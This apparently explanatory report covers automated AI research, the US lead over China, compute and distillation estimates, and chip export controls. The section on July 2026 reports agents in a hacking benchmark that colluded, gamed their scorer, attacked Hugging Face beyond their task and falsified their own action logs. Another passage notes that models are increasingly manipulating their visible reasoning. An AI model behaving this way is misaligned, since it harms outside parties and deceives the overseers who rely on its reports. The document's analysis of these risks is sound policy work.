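# The US lead in AI, export controls and agreement with China on pacing automated AI research

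## What is automated AI research, and why does the US lead over China matter to its risks?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The term covers partial automation, such as a programmer taking a few lines of code from a chatbot while working on a new model, and full automation, in which models would choose, run and interpret every experiment. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used a similarly broad definition in its summary of a July 2025 expert workshop, counting any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development.

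Building a new AI model takes both engineering and research. Engineers write the code, keep the machines running and oversee training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. Both kinds of work depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. Compute costs so much that only a few companies can build the most capable models. These models and the companies that build them are called the frontier. The best-known frontier companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American. Their strongest foreign competitors are Chinese and some months behind.

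If models took over enough of this work, each generation could build a more capable one, which would then do the same job better. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic's staff wrote that they had not reached that point and that it was not inevitable.

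### How much of the work AI does now

As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

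OpenAI measured effort instead. By mid-August, according to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running programs and using tools.) According to a November follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

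More code does not necessarily mean better models sooner. The best outside evidence on that point is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic gave METR's staff 11 weeks of access to internal benchmark scores, compute and staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviewees. According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration, and they tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

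Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes several weaknesses in the estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a public reply, writing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up risks handing others a roadmap (quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

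So outsiders have to take part of METR's judgement on trust. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, noted that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. METR had seen scores for models that Anthropic has not released, which may explain some of the difference. The evidence supports little more than a rough doubling at one company, on the kinds of task that are easy to score.

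### Why experts disagree about what comes next

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Even after a large discount for overestimation, that is far above 1.9. The usual explanation for the gap is bottlenecks. If AI does four fifths of the work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that part instantly, the job would go only five times faster. OpenAI's researchers expect something similar in their own work, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a growing share of people's time and compute limiting how many experiments anyone can run.

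People disagree about whether AI will be able to do that last fifth. Much of it depends on what researchers call taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth doing. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise over five months is more interesting than the scores themselves, which don't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher because Anthropic picked moments when people had erred.

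Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment, takes one of the faster views in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, roughly twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra adds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, makes the sceptical case against such a fast takeoff. IFP's staff thought full automation might bring a dramatic jump, or might only continue the present trend if useful data run short or if skill at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, does not carry over to messier work.

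Participants in CSET's workshop did not agree on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. According to the workshop summary, they disagreed because they started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the question, and an extreme scenario may be hard to detect or rule out before it arrives.

### Why speed is itself a risk

Much of the work of making AI safe does not speed up when AI progress does. If a safeguard takes six months to design and test, the models will be six months more advanced by the time it is ready. If progress doubles in speed, they will be a year more advanced, measured at the old pace. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each better model brings the next one sooner, so each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build its successor.

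Checking models for misalignment, the tendency to act against what their makers intended, is getting harder for reasons besides lack of time. One of OpenAI's main methods is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this method is becoming less effective, because newer models are better at manipulating their written reasoning and can do more without writing any. He has a commercial incentive to say otherwise. He concluded that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

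Improving security also takes time. Anthropic has tied its own acceleration threshold to specific steps that would make its models harder to steal and its internal development easier to monitor, and a company that reaches the threshold early will have done less of that work. Governments respond even more slowly. IFP's example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose release in 2026 marked a sharp jump in AI's ability to attack computer systems. In the most worrying scenarios, jumps of that size would come every week or every day. In some fields, perhaps including biology, defenders might never get a countermeasure out before the next new means of attack appears. IFP's staff call such risks plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence, which seems fair.

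Slower progress could also delay cures and reduce economic growth. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

### The events of July 2026

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates these worries. The company was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in an environment meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found a channel for leaving each other messages, where roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and tried to fool the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack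 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this fell outside their task. Their main aim, it seems, was to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they described as often unreliable, so the counts are estimates.

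OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards. The company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading advocate of fast development, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adjust (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed his mind about speed because of the attack and the acceleration itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he conceded that the damage was minimal, but he feared that a similar swarm, more capable and no better aligned, might be 6 to 12 months away.

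On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the frontier companies published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 signatures at first, and the programmer Simon Willison soon recorded 1,324. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that society may need the option to buy time. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

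The signatories of the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say which research a slowdown should cover, who would decide, or what part China would play. The letter also does not mention human extinction, which some signatories fear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this restraint was the letter's strength, because people who disagree about whether it is time to slow down could still agree to prepare for it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that the letter played down the danger. A tally on the day of publication put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, with senior researchers heavily represented.

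IFP judged that the letter's first claim, that the companies are moving rapidly towards full automation, has empirical support, while its claims that automation is dangerous and that pacing is a good response rest more on qualitative argument. IFP's staff also tried to describe what pacing would involve. A government would first specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and people out of that activity and into either spreading existing AI or safety research. Even with pacing, progress could still be faster than it is today.

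OpenAI has since accidentally tested the idea on a small scale. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Such pacing may therefore set a company back less than a halt would. It also adds little safety unless someone ensures that the freed computing power goes to something safer.

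### The dilemma, and two ways out

No company can solve this alone, and the signatories said no country can either. If the United States slowed its frontier companies and China did not slow its own, Chinese companies might overtake them. China's government would then have the more capable systems, with whatever military and economic advantage they bring. If neither country slowed, both would risk losing control of the systems they built.

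An Axios headline called the companies' version of this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The label fits the two countries only if racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is a good outcome for the racer. A government that expected a race to end in loss of control for everyone, itself included, would prefer to slow down if the other side did too, and its difficulty would be making sure that the other side had.

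A country that is several months ahead of its rival in AI can use some of those months for testing, security and alignment research and still be in front, while a country that is level with its rival falls a month behind for each month it delays. The first answer to the dilemma is therefore for the US to stay far enough ahead to slow down when necessary. This strategy needs no promise from Beijing, and it is why American debates about AI safety so often turn into debates about export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. But the US can slow down only until its lead is gone, and China's government may take a drive for a bigger lead as a reason to hurry.

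The second answer is for the two countries to slow down together. In principle, an agreement could last as long as both wanted it to, and neither would have to win the race first. But each would have to monitor its rival's most valuable research and trust that it would detect cheating in time to respond. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who signed the letter, suggested that an agreement could begin with only the United States and China.

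Most people who want pacing combine the two approaches. Amodei's plan starts with a commitment by Anthropic and ends with global coordination. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, as well as talks with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Other people reject slowing down altogether. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, disagreed.

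## How far ahead of China is the United States?

The longer the US lead, the longer American companies could slow down without losing it. Published estimates of its length vary widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lead at six and a half months, and reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said it is six to nine months.

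How far ahead the United States is depends partly on what "ahead" means. Most often it means the lag, the number of months since the best US models were as capable as the best Chinese models are now. Another measure is catch-up time, the number of months Chinese companies would need to match the best US models if those stopped improving today. Some people mean compute, which limits how many experiments a country can run and how many copies of its models it can use. Others mean how widely a country's businesses and armed forces use AI, and a country with weaker models could still lead in that sense.

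Lag and catch-up time can differ widely. Suppose the best US model scores 100 on some index, US scores have been rising by two points a month, and the best Chinese model scores 88. US models passed 88 six months ago, so the lag is six months. If Chinese scores rise by only one point a month, Chinese companies need twelve months to reach 100, so the catch-up time is twelve months. If an American company then releases a model that scores 106, the catch-up time rises to eighteen months, but the lag is still six because US models still passed 88 six months ago. Catch-up time could also be shorter than lag if the follower copies quickly.

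A government would want to know the catch-up time before ordering a pause, because the pause would use up that time. Nearly all published estimates measure the lag instead, because anyone can calculate it from past scores. Catch-up time is a forecast that depends on chips, talent and how much the follower learns from the leader.

### Estimates of the lag

According to the most widely cited estimate, from Epoch AI, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. Epoch's measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, and it finds the values that best predict all the observed scores. DeepSeek-V3.2, a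 Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored about the same in April 2025, so the lag was seven to eight months.

Epoch dates models by public release, which probably understates the lead. American companies often use a model internally for some time before they sell it, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months for this reason, which would make the average lead about nine months. The two months are the writer's personal estimate, which nobody outside the companies can check.

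Newer evaluations of single Chinese models disagree by a factor of three or four, mostly because they use different tests. DeepSeek's own results for its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, implied that it was about two months behind. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated eight months. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields, chose them before seeing any results, and combined the scores by a method much like Epoch's. DeepSeek's model matched the best American models on competition mathematics. It solved 46% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that is not fully public, compared with 79% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 44% on a private test of translating software between programming languages, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

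CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the comparison, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has found the same pattern. He put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Ihle thinks Chinese labs may be training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to, so the estimates from private tests deserve more weight.

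The lead looks smaller still on a third kind of measure, the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The Stanford AI Index for 2026, which War on the Rocks cites, found that the gap there had shrunk from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. This percentage gap doesn't convert into months, and voters may struggle to tell strong models apart on everyday questions.

Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence that the US lead is not secure. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on 12 of them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) points out that the list had no tests of cybersecurity, biology or long documents. K3 was about a month and a half behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3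 months behind on Epoch's index.

The British and American governments then jointly tested K3's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 took full control of the target program in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations read the results as a lag of about six months. But K3 did complete a simulated attack on a whole company network in one of ten attempts, so a model that lags in hacking can still be dangerous. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had put the lag of open models at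 six to ten months at the start of 2025 and later at four to seven, so it may have shortened somewhat.

Estimates of catch-up time are rarer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* projects when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview, which would score about 161 on Epoch's index, compared with 155.5 for Moonshot's K3. Moonshot's trend reaches 161 in late December 2026, and the trend for Chinese models as a whole reaches it in March 2027. Those dates are five to eight months after K3's release in July, a slightly longer gap than the lag.

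Since then, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year. At that rate, it would get from K3's score to 174 by about November 2027, a year after Fable 5.2's release. This projection is crude, because Moonshot's rate of progress could change and it has already released a successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The successor does not seem to have narrowed the gap much, though. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives its score on the revised Artificial Analysis index as 47, against 65 for Fable 5.2.

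### Why the compute ratios differ

Estimates of the US advantage in compute range from about 3.5:1 to 100:1, in large part because they compare different things.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, puts the ratio of US to Chinese compute at about 9 to 1. Other national figures are lower. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has landed in the US and about 10% in China, or roughly 7 to 1. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, gave the US 74% of high-end compute and China 14%, or roughly 5 to 1. Counting compute by location leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in places such as Malaysia, so it can exaggerate their disadvantage. The figure of 50 to 1, from 80,000 Hours, compares how much compute each country makes. Most of China's compute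 comes from American chips, so the ratio of compute each country can use is much smaller.

IFP estimated that the top US labs have about 16 times the compute of Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives 16 as the ratio between the countries, which is hard to reconcile with the national figures. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs work with ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese labs (reported in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*).

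Large Chinese companies are better placed than start-ups such as MiniMax, but they also spend less than their American rivals. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Parrack's smallest ratio, about 3.5 to 1, compares one leading US lab with one Chinese counterpart. It can be much lower than the national ratio of 9 to 1 because several American companies divide the US total. For both ratios to hold, the Chinese lab's share of China's compute must be about two and a half times the American lab's share of US compute. If Beijing pooled its companies' chips in one project, the gap between the two countries' leading projects would narrow further.

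Doubling a lab's compute also less than doubles its research speed, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-to-1 compute advantage makes research about 1.9 times faster when the two labs have equally capable models. This fits a square-root rule, under which a lab needs four times the compute to work twice as fast.

### How much of the gap does distillation close?

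Chinese models are only six or seven months behind, which is surprising if the top US labs have 16 times as much compute. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates from the past relationship between compute and capabilities that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP also estimates that this lead is cut by about 6.5 months by adversarial distillation, which means training a model on answers taken in bulk from a rival's model against the rival's terms.

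A compute ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to about 3.25 months per doubling. A 6.5-month lead corresponds to two doublings, so distillation has the same effect as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which would reduce the ratio to 4 to 1. The expected lag in months is 3.25 × log₂(R), where R is the effective compute ratio.

IFP calibrated the distillation part on evidence such as an experiment by DeepSeek, which trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. The version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark called MATH, against 97.3% for R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 62.1% against 71.5%. The smallest version scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Anson Ho of Epoch AI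 calculated from these results that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on the science questions and hundreds of times or more on mathematics, so an average of the savings covers a wide range.

Ho also looked for evidence across broader sets of tests. The open model Olmo 3, whose makers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Ho guessed, with low confidence, that distillation makes compute go several times further. IFP's factor of four falls within that range, but both estimates rely on the same R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft has estimated that the gap, now three to six months, could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan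 Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

The compute ratio matters at least as much as the distillation experiments. If the formula uses Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, the expected lag is about six months, which is close to the observed lag and leaves nothing for distillation to explain. Distillation may still explain part of the lag, because 3.5 to 1 describes one pair of companies and a larger ratio may fit the others better. But the estimate of 6.5 months depends on a compute figure that the companies don't publish in full.

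Distillation also helps more with some skills than others, so no single number of months applies to all of them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that it can produce large gains quickly where a lab has no training pipeline of its own. Ho adds that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general use, and that a model still needs reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to reason well across many settings.

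Distillation is only one way to learn from a leader. The writer in ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves effort by staying close behind another. Chinese labs can adopt methods that American labs have already shown to work, buy older training data at a fraction of its original price, read published research and perhaps steal secrets. The writer therefore suspects that following saves them more than 6.5 months. With a current lag of nine months, including unreleased models, that would put an unaided China more than 15 months behind, whereas compute alone predicts a lag of 13 months. One of the figures may be too high, or something besides compute, such as talent, may add to the American lead.

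A method that helps a company catch up will not necessarily help it take the lead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese press report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang argued that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

### Do Chinese labs get more out of each chip?

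A rival explanation for the short lag is that Chinese labs have learned to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that Epoch's researchers guess OpenAI used for o1, the first reasoning model. Chan describes several methods that Chinese companies have pushed hard because they are short of chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network processes each piece of text. Sparse attention lets a model skip many of the comparisons it would otherwise make between parts of a long text, and quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Chan accepts that distillation happens on a large scale but thinks it cannot fully explain the quality of Chinese models. CAISI's tests give the efficiency explanation some support, since DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on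 five of seven benchmarks.

In Epoch AI's essay, Ho replies that efficiency closes a gap in compute only if it helps the lab with less compute more than its rival. If both labs adopt a method that doubles what a chip can do, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Ho sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to discover such methods faster. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a lab with more of it can try more ideas. Some of the biggest advances, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, also bring greater gains at larger scale. Many of the most notable advances have come from labs with plenty of compute, such as OpenAI and Google. American companies can also hire many of the best researchers, and they pay junior staff about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

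Copying other labs' discoveries is faster than making them. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies followed o1 with reasoning models within months. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day it appeared would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Ho gives stronger evidence that copying has limits. MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy the results. American labs can also copy from Chinese labs by studying the open models and papers they publish.

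Ho thought distillation was the only one of these channels that clearly favoured the poorer lab, and doubted that it could make up for a tenfold shortage. Kimi K3 fits this view. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, while the Opus model that it beat on most of Moonshot's chosen tests seems to have about 1.5 trillion, so K3's results are partly due to its size, as well as to ingenuity. Ho accepted that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could make the argument wrong. In April 2026 Ho expected the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years, but was much less sure about the period after that, when China may make more of its own chips.

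### Being ahead in use

Parrack argues that a compute advantage of 9 to 1 would let the US run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces, even if the two countries' models were equally good. In a cyberattack, the US could set several AI defenders against each attacker. The number of AI systems that firms and armies actually use also depends on whether they want them and can fit them into their work.

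According to Chan, Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and to build it into robots. They put less emphasis on artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. Unitree, a Chinese company, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese open models have also overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, though American companies earn far more from theirs.

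Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans often mistake such strengths for evidence that China is about to take the lead at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot make up for missing chips. It also has many researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian concludes that such advantages would matter little during a slowdown. That seems right for the race to build the best model, but a country could have worse models and still get more use out of AI in its factories.

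## What do export controls and other protections do to the lead?

The US government has more influence over compute than over any other part of the American lead. Because China relies mostly on American chips, rules on who may buy or rent them affect how fast Chinese companies can build models. These rules do little to stop a Chinese company from training on an American model's answers or stealing the model itself, so the lead also depends on how well American companies protect their models.

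### Why governments can control AI chips

Most steps in making an AI chip depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia and a few other American companies, including AMD, Google and Amazon, design the leading chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of them. Each processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Nearly all of that memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US. TSMC prints the finest patterns on a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

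All of these companies are in the US or in places friendly to it, and their factories rely on American tools and software. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that a foreign factory makes with American technology can therefore need an American export licence even if it never passes through the US.

China has its own chip designers, chiefly Huawei, and a large manufacturer, SMIC, but SMIC cannot buy EUV machines. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser lines, so it must expose the same layer several times to print fine ones. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, which lowers the yield (the share of chips on each wafer that work). SMIC does not publish yields for its AI chips.

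### Selling chips to China

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some equipment for making them. In October 2023 it tightened the limits with one rule for chips and another, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), for chipmaking equipment. The bureau said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage.

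Two more rules dealt with foreign factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended American control over goods that other countries make with American technology. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless checks on its designer show otherwise. In the same week of January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and did not replace it for eighteen months.

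President Trump then loosened the limits on direct sales, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Until then the bureau had presumed it would refuse a licence for any such chip. It now decides case by case for chips that exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes per second with their memory and have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

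The exporter also has to show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and that shipments of that chip to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Each shipment must pass through the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests a sample and the government collects a 25% tariff. The government still refuses by default to license exports of more powerful chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell line.

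In November 2026 a House committee published data on these licences. According to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties, and the bureau had approved 879,868 by 11 May. Of these, 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Eastland and Ford noted in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that the Pentagon had listed Tencent as a company linked to China's military more than a year before.

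Far fewer chips arrived. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that Nvidia had shipped "very few", according to the South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, before it stopped shipping them without explaining why. By then about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), because Beijing had not let the chips in. It wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. For much of 2026, then, Beijing did more than Washington to limit legal sales of the H200.

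The ban on Blackwell sales is a bureau's policy, so an administration could drop it as easily as Trump dropped the ban on the H200. The AI Overwatch Act would write the Blackwell ban into law for at least 18 months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the act by 42 votes to 2 in January (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add it and two other bills, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three will probably become law, but none had as of early December.

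### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to use it over the internet. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power was a service, not an export. Companies built data centres full of American chips across Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced US chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in such data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China.

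The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts remote access to advanced chips. Anyone who exports or transfers these chips now needs a licence if they know that the receiving data centre gives companies headquartered in China, or in about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The table uses the National Law Review's figures to show how few chips add up to 12 million TPP.

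| Chip | TPP per chip | Direct sale to China | Chips needed to exceed the rental limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Case by case | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Case by case | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Presumption of refusal | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | Presumption of refusal | 223 |

Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit allows small experiments but not a serious training run. Sellers must also identify their customers' customers, including indirect owners. If a data centre refuses to disclose this information, the bureau presumes the seller knows that the sale would break the rules. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence,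 unless the buyer has an American parent company.

The rule still has gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips used there have not been exported. It also exempts recommender systems, which choose videos or products for users. ByteDance runs one of the largest, for TikTok, and also trains AI models, so officials would have to determine from outside whether it was using a given set of chips for recommendations or for training.

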